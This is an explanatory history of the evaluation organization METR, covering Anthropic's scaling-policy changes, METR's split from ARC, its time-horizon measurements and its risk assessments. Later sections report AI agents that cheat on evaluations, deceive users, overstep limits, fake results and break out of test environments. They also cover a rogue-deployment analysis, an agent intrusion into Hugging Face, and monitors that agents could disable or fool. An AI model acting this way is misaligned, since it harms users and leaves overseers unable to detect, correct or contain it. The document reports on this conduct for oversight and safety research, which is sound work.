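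Christiano estimated that very good policies, implemented effectively, might cut the risk tenfold. One commenter found this "wild," arguing that most of the danger came from how hard alignment might turn out to be, and that a few years' delay would do little to change this. The commenter estimated that even a strong international treaty would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe only from about 60% to about 50%.

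They disagreed mainly about what would happen after an alarming test result. Christiano expected that clear signs of danger would probably appear before a catastrophe, and that a very good policy would then force a pause for as long as the problem required, while a lot of money and attention went into solving it. He added that his tenfold figure assumed governments would coordinate internationally to regulate AI, so it is weak evidence of what voluntary policies could achieve alone. He conceded that even after a tenfold cut, private companies could still be causing a 1% risk of extinction, that people could reasonably refuse to call this responsible, and that the name might be wrong. His main worry was whether companies would adopt good policies and follow them.

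### What became of the policies

Eleven other companies followed Anthropic in adopting similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI. Williams and Freund also write that the frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. This supports Christiano's prediction that voluntary policies would help advance regulation, although it doesn't show what lawmakers would have done without them.

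In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the 2023 policy and reported several lapses, which it judged to pose minimal risk. It had finished one round of tests three days late. More significantly, some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step. The company also made it easier to loosen the policy's restrictions. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version had allowed this only in an "extreme emergency," for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed it if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

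The tests became less decisive as models improved. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. It acknowledged that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than it would have liked.

Two weeks later Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Version 3.0 of its policy separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The first list is fairly modest and mostly keeps existing safeguards in place. Protecting model weights from theft by hostile states is now only a recommendation for the industry. In place of the old commitment, Anthropic publishes a list of safety goals that it considers nonbinding, and a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models. Outside reviewers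 examine some of these reports, and METR has been one of them.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 8, 2026) gives one reason for the change. If one company stopped to improve its safeguards while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." Williams and Freund report a second reason. Reaching a threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had reached one.

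Karnofsky, once ARC Evals' adviser and by then at Anthropic, led the work on version 3.0.

Williams and Freund at first disliked the change, mainly because it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They came to see it more favorably because they had already doubted that the company would ever really pause, and they preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. But they noted that many people had understood the commitment as binding and that Anthropic had not corrected them. They also worried that other companies would weaken their own policies without offering anything in return.

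On the central point, simeon_c was largely right. Faced with competition, the situation the exception had been written for, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause rather than invoke the exception. It could do this because it had the power to rewrite its own policy. Christiano had seen this weakness in 2023, when he wrote that having the company's board approve changes was much better than nothing, but that effective independent oversight would be better still.

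On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company faced growing criticism from the AI safety community and that its shares rose on the news. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) combined the announcement with proposals for legislation. Since April the policy had stated explicitly that Anthropic was free to pause whenever it saw fit, so the company can also end the pause on its own judgment. Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current on December 2.

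## September to December 2023: the separation

On September 19, 2023, the day Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy, ARC Evals announced that it planned to leave ARC "in the coming months." On December 4 it announced that its "incubation period" at ARC was ending and that it was becoming a standalone nonprofit called METR. Both dates come from *Updates*, METR's list of its announcements. METR was still legally part of ARC on December 4, the date usually given for the separation, and the two did not finish separating until May 2024.

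### A new name for the same work

The team could hardly have kept the name ARC Evals after leaving ARC. The new name, METR, stands for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, which fits Barnes's practice of deriving tests from threat models. METR's home page, *metr.org*, gave the pronunciation as "meter" without explaining the choice, but the reference to a measuring instrument was probably intended.

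Little else on the home page had changed by the following February, and most of the text came word for word from the page ARC Evals had used before the split. METR still focused on autonomous replication, worked with OpenAI and Anthropic, and called its work "early-stage and experimental." Barnes still ran it, with Christiano and Holden Karnofsky as advisers. METR described ARC as the project's previous home and had dropped the remark that the project was largely siloed from ARC's other work. The team's old address on ARC's site now leads to METR's pages.

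### The legal and financial separation

In its tax return for 2023, republished on the website Siviq, ARC wrote that the evaluations project "will be spinning out to form a separate legal entity in 2024." The IRS received this return only in November 2024, according to Cause IQ, a website with data on nonprofits. The separation was complete by then, so the future tense must describe how things stood at the end of 2023. In its next return, also on Siviq, ARC reported that it had completed the spin-out in May 2024 and discontinued its evaluation program.

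ARC gave METR $4,477,169 in cash, listing the purpose as "Program Spin-off," and $76,766 in other assets. Together these equaled 64% of ARC's net assets at the end of 2023. The $76,766 exactly matches the fall in the value of ARC's equipment, net of depreciation, during 2024, so ARC evidently handed over nearly all its equipment, keeping only $134 worth.

METR's first tax return, for 2024, is on ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* page. METR's net assets at the end of that year equaled its surplus for the year, so it had started 2024 with no net assets. It paid Barnes $172,737, and a related organization paid her another $75,637. Both organizations also paid five of her colleagues. The related organization must be ARC, because it paid one of them, Kyle Scott, the same amount that ARC reported as his salary. ARC therefore paid a little under a third of Barnes's salary for the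 year, which is about what you would expect if the staff changed employers in the spring.

Scott was secretary and treasurer of both organizations during 2024, and at the end of the year METR still owed ARC $490,179.

METR relied on ARC in smaller ways too. In February 2024 it published a review of what it called its first full year of operation. The opening, which the news aggregator PulseAugur reproduces, included a link for donors to ARC's page on a donation website. ARC's recruiting page advertised engineering jobs under the heading "ARC Evals (Now METR)." But METR was already using the new name to find help. On December 16, 2023, it offered payment for ideas, specifications and working versions of hard tasks for testing AI agents. At about the same time, it offered to pay for hard debugging problems, at $200 each or $60 an hour, whichever was more.

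Barnes led METR until April 26, 2024, shortly before the legal separation was complete. METR's president, Emma Abele, then became executive director, and Barnes became head of research. Christiano led ARC's theory team at the time of the split. By the time ARC filed its return for 2024, Jacob Hilton, one of the theorists, was its president and Christiano was a board member.

### Two teams of very different sizes

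ARC reported 28 employees for 2023, up from 8 the year before, and its spending rose from $1.4 million to $6.3 million. Nearly all of the new work was in evaluations.

| | Theory | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Direct spending in 2023 | $938,180 | $4,163,939 |
| Leader | Paul Christiano | Beth Barnes |
| Staff | Christiano, Mark Xu and Jacob Hilton, with some temporary members | Probably most of ARC's other employees, with many contractors |
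| People it sought | Researchers with a theoretical background | Engineers, machine-learning researchers and contractors |
| Main work in 2023 | Methods for reasoning about neural networks, and a mathematics prize | Tests of AI agents, and a proposal for company safety policies |
| Outside collaborators | Five visiting researchers | OpenAI and Anthropic |

The remaining $1.2 million went on management and fundraising. ARC did not publish the number of employees in each team, but its 2023 recruitment notice, *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers*, gives the size of the theory team.

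ARC's other costs suggest how differently the teams worked. It spent $1.09 million on research contractors in 2023, about three-quarters of its total spending in 2022. Its spending on information technology rose from about $22,000 to $638,000. ARC did not divide these costs between the teams, but the theorists ran few experiments, so most of the increase was probably for testing models. Outside the United States, ARC paid 24 technical contractors a total of about $288,000 and paid $650 to two recipients of a prize for mathematical research.

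The evaluators had the larger public reputation. In a job notice from late 2023, *Generalist Software Engineer, Web Dev and ML focus*, ARC Evals took credit for making tests of autonomous replication standard and pointed out that AI companies had promised the White House they would run such tests. It also wrote that several leading companies were building evaluation teams inspired by its work, and that the British government and Barack Obama had mentioned it. The team may have exaggerated its influence to attract applicants, and the companies might have taken up such tests anyway. But OpenAI had published the team's findings on GPT-4, and according to the notice Anthropic had credited the team for its scaling policy.

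The theorists' results were harder for outsiders to appreciate. The team was following up a 2022 paper, *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, which ARC hoped would help with ELK. *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers* described the aim as a framework for "formal heuristic arguments" about how neural networks behave. A machine could check such an argument, as it can check a formal proof, but the conclusion would be uncertain and new considerations could overturn it. ARC also offered an international prize for solving a problem in matrix completion, which means filling in the missing entries of a grid of numbers so that the whole grid satisfies some condition. It warned applicants that the prize problems were unusually difficult. The theory team also ran some proof-of-concept experiments that year, so ARC would keep some empirical work when the evaluators left.

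### The reason ARC gave: growth

METR's short summaries of the two announcements give no reason for the separation, and neither they nor ARC's tax returns identify who proposed it or when the decision was made. ARC came closest to an explanation in its 2023 return, where it wrote that the evaluations project "grew quickly in 2023, becoming the majority of the organization's expenses," and mentioned forming a separate legal entity in the next sentence. ARC did not write that the growth caused the split, but growth is the only one of the likely reasons that either organization implied.

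The figures support ARC's account. Evaluations made up 66% of ARC's spending in 2023, more than four times as much as theory. The shift had begun by 2022, when ARC reported hiring six people for evaluations. It had only eight employees that year, according to Intellispect. In its 2022 return, ARC listed assessing the capabilities of cutting-edge systems first in its mission description. The 2023 return described only the aim of aligning future systems with human interests, so on paper ARC had already gone back to its original purpose.

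Growth made it practical for the evaluators to leave, because donors had started to support them by name. Growth alone did not force them out, since ARC could have become mainly an evaluation organization with a small theory department. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, lists a recommended grant of $1,401,000 for the team on a page from July 2023. Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs give money, gave $1,846,000 for the team's general support, according to Cause IQ. If both grants arrived in full, they would have covered more than three-quarters of what the team spent in 2023, making it less dependent on ARC.

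METR gives a slightly different account when it describes its time at ARC as "incubation", which implies that ARC was only ever meant to be a temporary home. This may be true, but before the split ARC Evals described itself simply as "housed" at ARC, and the team may have adopted the term "incubation" after it decided to leave.

### Reasons that the circumstances support

The team said that its work was largely siloed from the rest of ARC, but did not give this as its reason for leaving. The silo probably made the separation easier, because the teams had no joint research program to divide and the theorists did not need the evaluators' software or contractors. However, the work had been siloed since 2022, so the silo does not explain why the team left in 2023. It is better evidence that ARC had little to lose from the split than evidence that anyone wanted it.

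Recruitment is a more plausible motive. ARC Evals wanted engineers who could build prototypes quickly in common web languages, and it warned that the job might not suit people who wanted "challenging algorithmic problems," since most of the coding would be fairly straightforward. ARC's theorists wanted almost the opposite kind of person and described some of their research problems as purely mathematical. ARC spent $190,897 on recruitment in 2023, nearly all of it charged to its research programs. An engineer who looked up the Alignment Research Center would have found an organization founded to do theory. A new employer with its own name could describe itself more clearly.

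This evidence is still only circumstantial. Universities and AI companies employ both mathematicians and web developers, and ARC had managed to hire both. Nobody at either organization appears to have complained in these notices that the shared name discouraged applicants.

### Reasons that remain conjecture

Confidentiality might have been a reason for the split. The evaluators tested unreleased models under nondisclosure agreements, while the theorists published prizes and open problems for outsiders to work on. A separate organization would give fewer people access to a company's secrets and would keep ARC out of any dispute over a leak. ARC spent $80,000 on cybersecurity in 2023, almost all of it for its research programs, which suggests that at least one of the teams had sensitive material. But ARC could restrict access without a new nonprofit, and the silo must already have restricted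 it to some extent. Christiano, the person most likely to carry information from one team to the other, remained an adviser to METR after the split. Neither ARC's returns nor the job notices connect secrecy with the decision.

The demands on Christiano's time are a more persuasive explanation, though also conjecture. In 2023 he led the theory team, chaired ARC's board and advised the evaluators. He was also the last author of their August paper and helped design their proposal for scaling policies. After Karnofsky left the board in April, Christiano and Daniel Dewey were its only voting members and shared responsibility for the whole organization. ARC's spending more than quadrupled that year, and most of it went to a project that Christiano did not run day to day. The separation relieved him of responsibility for that project but let him keep advising it. It is unclear how much time this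 saved him, because Barnes was already managing the project.

Barnes's own time was limited too. She was still a fairly new manager, and less than five months after the name change she handed over the top job and returned to leading research. The evaluators may have needed their own full management team more than they needed independence from ARC's managers. That would fit the project's growth, but it is a guess based on the order of events.

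An outsider might first think that ARC Evals separated to be a more credible independent tester. ARC Evals had written that if an AI system posed a significant risk of global catastrophe, the decision to develop or release it "can't lie only with the company that creates it." It was considering whether to certify companies that met voluntary safety standards. A certifier should have no other interest in the result, and ARC potentially had one. Christiano had planned for ARC to promote its alignment method to companies and to consult for them. If ARC had succeeded, its evaluators might have had to judge whether a model trained by ARC's own method was safe.

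This conflict was remote in 2023, because ARC had no finished method to promote and the evaluators were testing what models could do, not whether they were aligned. Most doubts about the team's independence would have concerned its dealings with OpenAI and Anthropic. Leaving ARC did not change those dealings, since ARC was already a separate nonprofit with no control over either company. A wish to look independent could still have been a motive, but the returns, home pages and job notices contain no direct evidence of it.

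### No sign of a quarrel

The team does not seem to have left because of a falling-out. A week after announcing that it would leave, it publicly credited Christiano with much of the thinking behind its policy proposal. ARC then handed over $4.5 million, kept the staff on its payroll until METR could pay them, and let METR use its donation and recruiting pages. The two organizations shared an officer for part of 2024. A dispute would not normally appear in tax returns or job notices, so the lack of any complaint there is weak evidence that they parted on good terms. The months of cooperation are better evidence, because people on bad terms would have found most of these arrangements difficult to keep up.

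There is no sign either that ARC's leaders had decided the theory was failing. ARC hired two people for the theory team in 2023 and was looking for more. It paused the search in January 2024 but expected to reopen it. ARC's spending on theory doubled to $1.9 million in 2024, even though its total income fell by almost half. Christiano stayed with the theorists when the teams separated. If he had lost confidence in the theory, he could have stayed with the evaluations project, which had more money and was already influencing policy.

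## METR on its own, 2024 to 2026

METR began 2024 with no net assets and a set of tests on which the best AI agents failed almost every hard task. Money was soon no longer its main problem, but models kept becoming too capable for its tests to measure. METR also came to argue that testing a model just before its release misses much of the danger.

### Leaders, staff and money

Emma Abele took over from Barnes in April 2024 and has been on leave since February 2025. According to METR's *Emma Abele*, she still advises the organization and sits on its board. Barnes leads METR again as chief executive, and Chris Painter, who helped frame the 2023 proposal for scaling policies, is president. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June mentions a new chief operating officer.

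METR lists 25 technical staff and seven people in operations, besides its leaders and policy staff. In 2023, all of ARC had 28 employees, including its theorists. Megan Kinniment and Lucas Sato, who are listed first on the August 2023 paper, still work at METR. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote ARC's report on eliciting latent knowledge with Christiano and Xu, has also joined. Barnes has explained that AI companies' arguments for the safety of their models are growing more complex and depend on details of how the companies trained them. To judge those arguments, METR needs researchers who might otherwise work at the companies, and it has to compete with the companies to hire them.

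The first large grant came in October 2024 through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the nonprofit TED. The project raised about $38 million for Canary, a collaboration between METR and the research institute RAND to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) puts METR's share at about $17 million, nearly four times what ARC had transferred to it when the two separated. METR would study AI systems' ability to act as autonomous agents, and RAND would concentrate on how people might misuse them.

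On August 14, 2026, METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. The announcement gives no timetable for payment. METR plans to spend the money on a wider range of work than Canary covered, including investigating incidents, testing the systems that companies use to monitor their agents, and tracking recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. Its donors include people from the trading firm Jane Street, several large American foundations and the British government's AI Security Institute. METR takes no money from AI companies, though it uses their models free of charge.

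### How the time horizon works

The 2023 tests could not show how fast models were approaching the ability to replicate themselves. Every agent had failed the eight hardest tasks, and a model that comes close to completing a task scores the same zero as one that is far from completing it.

METR proposed a common scale in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The paper rates a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to do it. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time.

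METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to do each task as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person took 30 minutes and another two hours, the task would count as one hour. Some tasks have no reliable timings, so METR uses estimates for them.

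The model acts through a scaffolding program like those used in 2023. METR first adjusts this program on a separate, smaller set of tasks to remove failures unrelated to the model's ability. The model then makes six attempts at each of more than a hundred tasks. Afterwards, people review the runs in which the model may have cheated and rescore them if necessary. The process usually takes a week or two.

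Finally METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the chance of success for a task of any length. If *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's horizon and *b* is the slope, the chance of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*b* × log₂(*h*/*t*)))

The logarithm counts doublings, so the step from one minute to two counts the same as the step from one hour to two. The slope determines how quickly success falls with each doubling. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithm is zero and *p* is one half.

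Suppose a hypothetical model has a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. A 240-minute task is two doublings beyond the horizon, so the exponent is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and *p* = 1 / (1 + e^1.2), or about 23%.

| Time a skilled person needs | Chance that the invented model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 77% |
| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 60 minutes | 50% |
| 120 minutes | 35% |
| 240 minutes | 23% |

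The same model succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of about 12 minutes. A company that needed reliable work would care more about the 12-minute figure than the one-hour figure. METR publishes both the 50% and 80% horizons, but not a 99% horizon, which would require many more very short tasks and be far more sensitive to a few broken ones.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long a task takes people, not how long the model works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

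The comparison is also with someone new to the project, such as a freelancer or a recent hire. A person who already knows the code might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner. METR also chose tasks, mostly in software, that had clear instructions and results a computer could score. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic checks.

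### From under an hour to more than a day

In March 2025 METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 50 minutes. The horizons of leading models had been doubling roughly every seven months for six years. METR expected that if this trend continued, in under a decade agents would do a large share of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. A later version of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), uses OpenAI's o3 as its example of a frontier model, with a horizon of about 110 minutes.

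| Measurement published | Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About 50 minutes |
| April 2025 | o3 | About 110 minutes |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | About 2 hours 17 minutes |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| November 2026 | Best public models, on new and harder tasks | Up to 27 hours |

By early 2026 METR was running out of tasks hard enough to tell the best models apart. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours and wrote that she did not take the 12-hour estimate literally. METR had few very long tasks, and for many of those it had guessed how long people would take. Small decisions in the analysis also mattered more now. In March METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered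 recent models' horizons by up to 20% but changed older models' horizons less, according to *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026). In May it added a warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

METR wrote new tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published results for them on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The best public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimization, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested. At the old pace of one doubling every seven months, the 50-minute horizon of March 2025 would have grown to only about six hours by November 2026. The comparison is rough because the tasks have changed, but that is unlikely to account for such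 a large gap.

Cotra's own forecast shows how hard it has been to keep up. In January 2026 her best guess for the end of the year was 24 hours, but by March she thought this much too conservative. The November figure is close to her original guess, but it comes from tasks that did not exist when she made that guess.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside reanalysis, tested how far the trend depends on METR's choices. It allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including people's failed attempts, which METR's average leaves out. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less certain. Counting the failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The results therefore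 support METR's estimate of the pace of progress much more strongly than its figure for any single model. The reanalysis did not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which could also affect the doubling time.

A different objection concerns the curve's logarithm, which assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and estimated the relationship from 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If Fithian is right, part of the early growth required less improvement in ability than the curve implied, and the gains since the spring of 2025 are more impressive than the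 same multiples would have been a few years before.

A bigger question is how much the tasks resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style horizons with data that OpenAI and Google had released on AI use inside their own companies. At 80% success, the METR-style figures were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. METR had not measured these figures, which were estimates converted from models' scores on a separate index, so the gap doesn't show that METR mistimed its tasks. But it is good evidence against reading a one-day horizon as the ability to do a day of an employee's work, which METR had also warned against.

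The November update includes tasks that need judgment, and models did badly on some of them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes coverage in *MIT Technology Review*, describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

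A plausible explanation is that companies train models heavily on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics. There is no quick check for whether a research direction is worth pursuing. Models are nonetheless improving at this kind of work. A year earlier, METR's staff had rated models' evaluation designs "clearly below the bar," and they now rate those of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar." Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on such tasks will remain hard to establish. Human graders have to score the work, and a verdict of "borderline" is much harder to plot than whether a program runs.

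### The developers who were slower with AI

A horizon measures what an agent can do alone. To find out how much AI helped people in their ordinary work, METR ran a randomized controlled trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. They worked on 246 real tasks in repositories (collections of code) they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI tools. This made it unlikely that one group of tasks would be much harder than the other, so METR could attribute a difference in completion times to the tools.

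Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and outside experts had predicted a cut of 38% to 39%, according to METR's summary on the website of the mathematics educator 3Blue1Brown. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for June to August adds that the developers still believed AI was making them faster.

METR described the result as a snapshot of early-2025 tools in one setting. These developers knew their own code very well, so an assistant had less to add, and somebody working on an unfamiliar project might have gained more. METR also ran an AI agent on a few of the trial's tasks, and the agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a manual review. This helps to reconcile the slowdown with the rising time horizons, because on most of METR's tasks an agent gets full marks for code that passes the tests, but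 a developer has to fix whatever the tests missed before publishing the code.

Newer data in METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) suggest that the slowdown had ended and AI had begun to speed developers up, and METR was changing the design of the study. METR also surveyed 349 technical workers in 2026, who estimated that AI made their work 1.6 to 2.1 times as valuable, according to METR posts collected in the website backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. Such estimates call for caution because the developers in the 2025 trial were wrong about whether AI helped them at all, a finding that probably holds up better now than the 19% slowdown.

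### From testing models to assessing companies

METR still tests individual models before release. It evaluated OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024, GPT-5 in 2025, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 in 2026. These tests have become more thorough than ARC Evals' tests of GPT-4. For GPT-5, OpenAI answered a checklist about factors that could have made the results misleading. METR also used AI to read the model's written reasoning, and judged it unlikely that GPT-5 was deliberately underperforming.

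But a company can use a model for its own research long before the public gets it. In January 2025 METR argued that because models can be dangerous before public deployment, testing them just before release does not adequately manage the risk. An agent working inside an AI company may have access to the company's code and computers, unlike a customer's agent. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for September to November set a new aim of assessing the near-term risk of losing control of AI across the industry.

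The first result was METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published on May 19, 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. They also provided non-public information about how they used and monitored AI and how fast it was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company and, once the companies had approved what could be disclosed, a public report covering all four. METR had far better access than ARC Evals had had to GPT-4, although a company could withdraw without explanation at any point before approving the disclosures.

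METR looked into the possibility of a "rogue deployment," a group of AI agents running without human knowledge or permission. This resembles the takeover that Barnes's contractors acted out in 2022, except that these agents were already in use inside the company. METR organized its evidence under means, motive and opportunity.

Agents had some of the means. When progress was easy to check, they completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. In MirrorCode, a test METR developed with the research group Epoch AI, an agent must recreate a complex program in another programming language without seeing the original code. Agents did much worse at strategic judgment, stealth, and anticipating what an opponent would do, all of which an agent would need to hide from its own company.

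The evidence on motive was mixed. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish or appear to have finished. In some apparently successful runs on long tasks, the agent had cheated. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent did something egregious to gain long-term power.

As for opportunity, METR thought companies could probably catch misbehavior by reading the models' reasoning, because the best models still needed to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. The companies' monitoring systems had caught many harmful actions, but the systems varied in quality, and an agent could in principle disable or fool them.

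METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the ability, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company made a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

"Plausibly" covers a wide range of probabilities, and METR gave no number. Its upper limit on what the agents could do is more useful. METR could set that limit with some confidence because it had tested the companies' best internal models and knew something about the safeguards around them. ARC Evals had said less about GPT-4, even though the question was easier and the model much weaker.

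METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. Meanwhile, it assessed one company on a narrower question in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the increase. METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. It was free to publish its conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to take the estimate largely on trust. METR added that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations.

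METR staff have also tested the systems with which Anthropic and OpenAI monitor agents inside their companies, and found new vulnerabilities at both.

### The Hugging Face incident and the Senate

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. By the end of that month METR had proposed that AI companies systematically track such incidents and that independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. METR wanted investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyze their training data so they could find the cause.

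METR then investigated the incident. On August 26, it published a brief account of the agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration, which CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework* lists as further reading. This was a new kind of work for METR. An investigator can start from something an agent has done, while an evaluator usually has to guess what an agent would do in the real world from tests that it may recognize as tests.

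On September 30 a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI." Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that the subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, had invited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who declined to appear. Chris Painter testified for METR. In his written statement, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) told the senators that policymakers needed reliable, factual information about what people had observed AI systems do. He discussed the Hugging Face incident, similar patterns across the industry, and ways to anticipate the next incident.

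Hawley was more interested in liability, and wanted AI developers to face the same kind as the makers of other products, according to Krishnan (2026) in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*. Courts applying such a rule would need someone to establish what an agent did and why, and METR had just asked companies to give independent researchers the access to do that.

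### From capabilities to behavior and safeguards

METR now says it studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. It says it used to focus on what agents can do. More recently, it has also studied whether agents might take actions no human intended, and whether people could detect and contain those actions.

Barnes's 2022 rule made this change likely, because it let her team put off alignment only while models were too weak to be dangerous. Agents could now plausibly start a rogue deployment, even if only a small one, so much of the reason for waiting is gone. METR had to remove finding and fixing software security flaws from its list of things AI would probably be able to do one day, because AI can now do both.

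METR's capability tests had also been producing evidence about how models behave. In 2025 it found that models were cheating on its evaluations, even though their written reasoning showed they knew this went against what users wanted. METR then studied how well written reasoning reveals what a model is doing. It gave models questions they could answer only with a clue. When a model had to reason at length to use the clue, its reasoning almost always contained enough for an automatic monitor to detect this. The use of simpler clues was harder to detect.

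In experiments from January 2026, METR gave agents a secret second task alongside their official one and had another model monitor them for signs of it. The monitor's success rate depended on how strong it was compared with the agent. If that holds more generally, a company that uses last year's model to monitor this year's should expect to miss more secret tasks.

METR still has no measure of an agent's inclinations as simple as the time horizon. For the Frontier Risk Report, it gave little weight to benchmarks of models' propensities or to staged demonstrations of misalignment. It relied more on incidents that companies had reported publicly or disclosed to it privately, and on cheating it had caught in its own tests.

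## How independent METR is from the companies it assesses

Leaving ARC hardly affected METR's relations with OpenAI and Anthropic. Those relations depend on who pays for METR's work, who gives it access, who controls what it publishes, who its staff know, and whether a company has to act on its findings. METR is most independent financially, and it has no legal authority.

### Money and free tokens

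Donations pay for nearly all of METR's work. METR takes no funding from AI companies and cannot accept gifts "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees." A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says the organization accepts no compensation for assessing companies or their models.

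The companies do give METR free tokens, the units of text they charge for when people use their models. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, treats these as payment in kind, since tokens are the main thing the companies sell and METR's are worth millions of dollars. This is a fair objection, but METR has raised enough money that it could probably buy much of what it now gets free. It could not buy access to an unreleased model at any price, so a company that wanted to pressure METR would have more leverage if it threatened to withdraw that access than if it threatened to stop providing free tokens.

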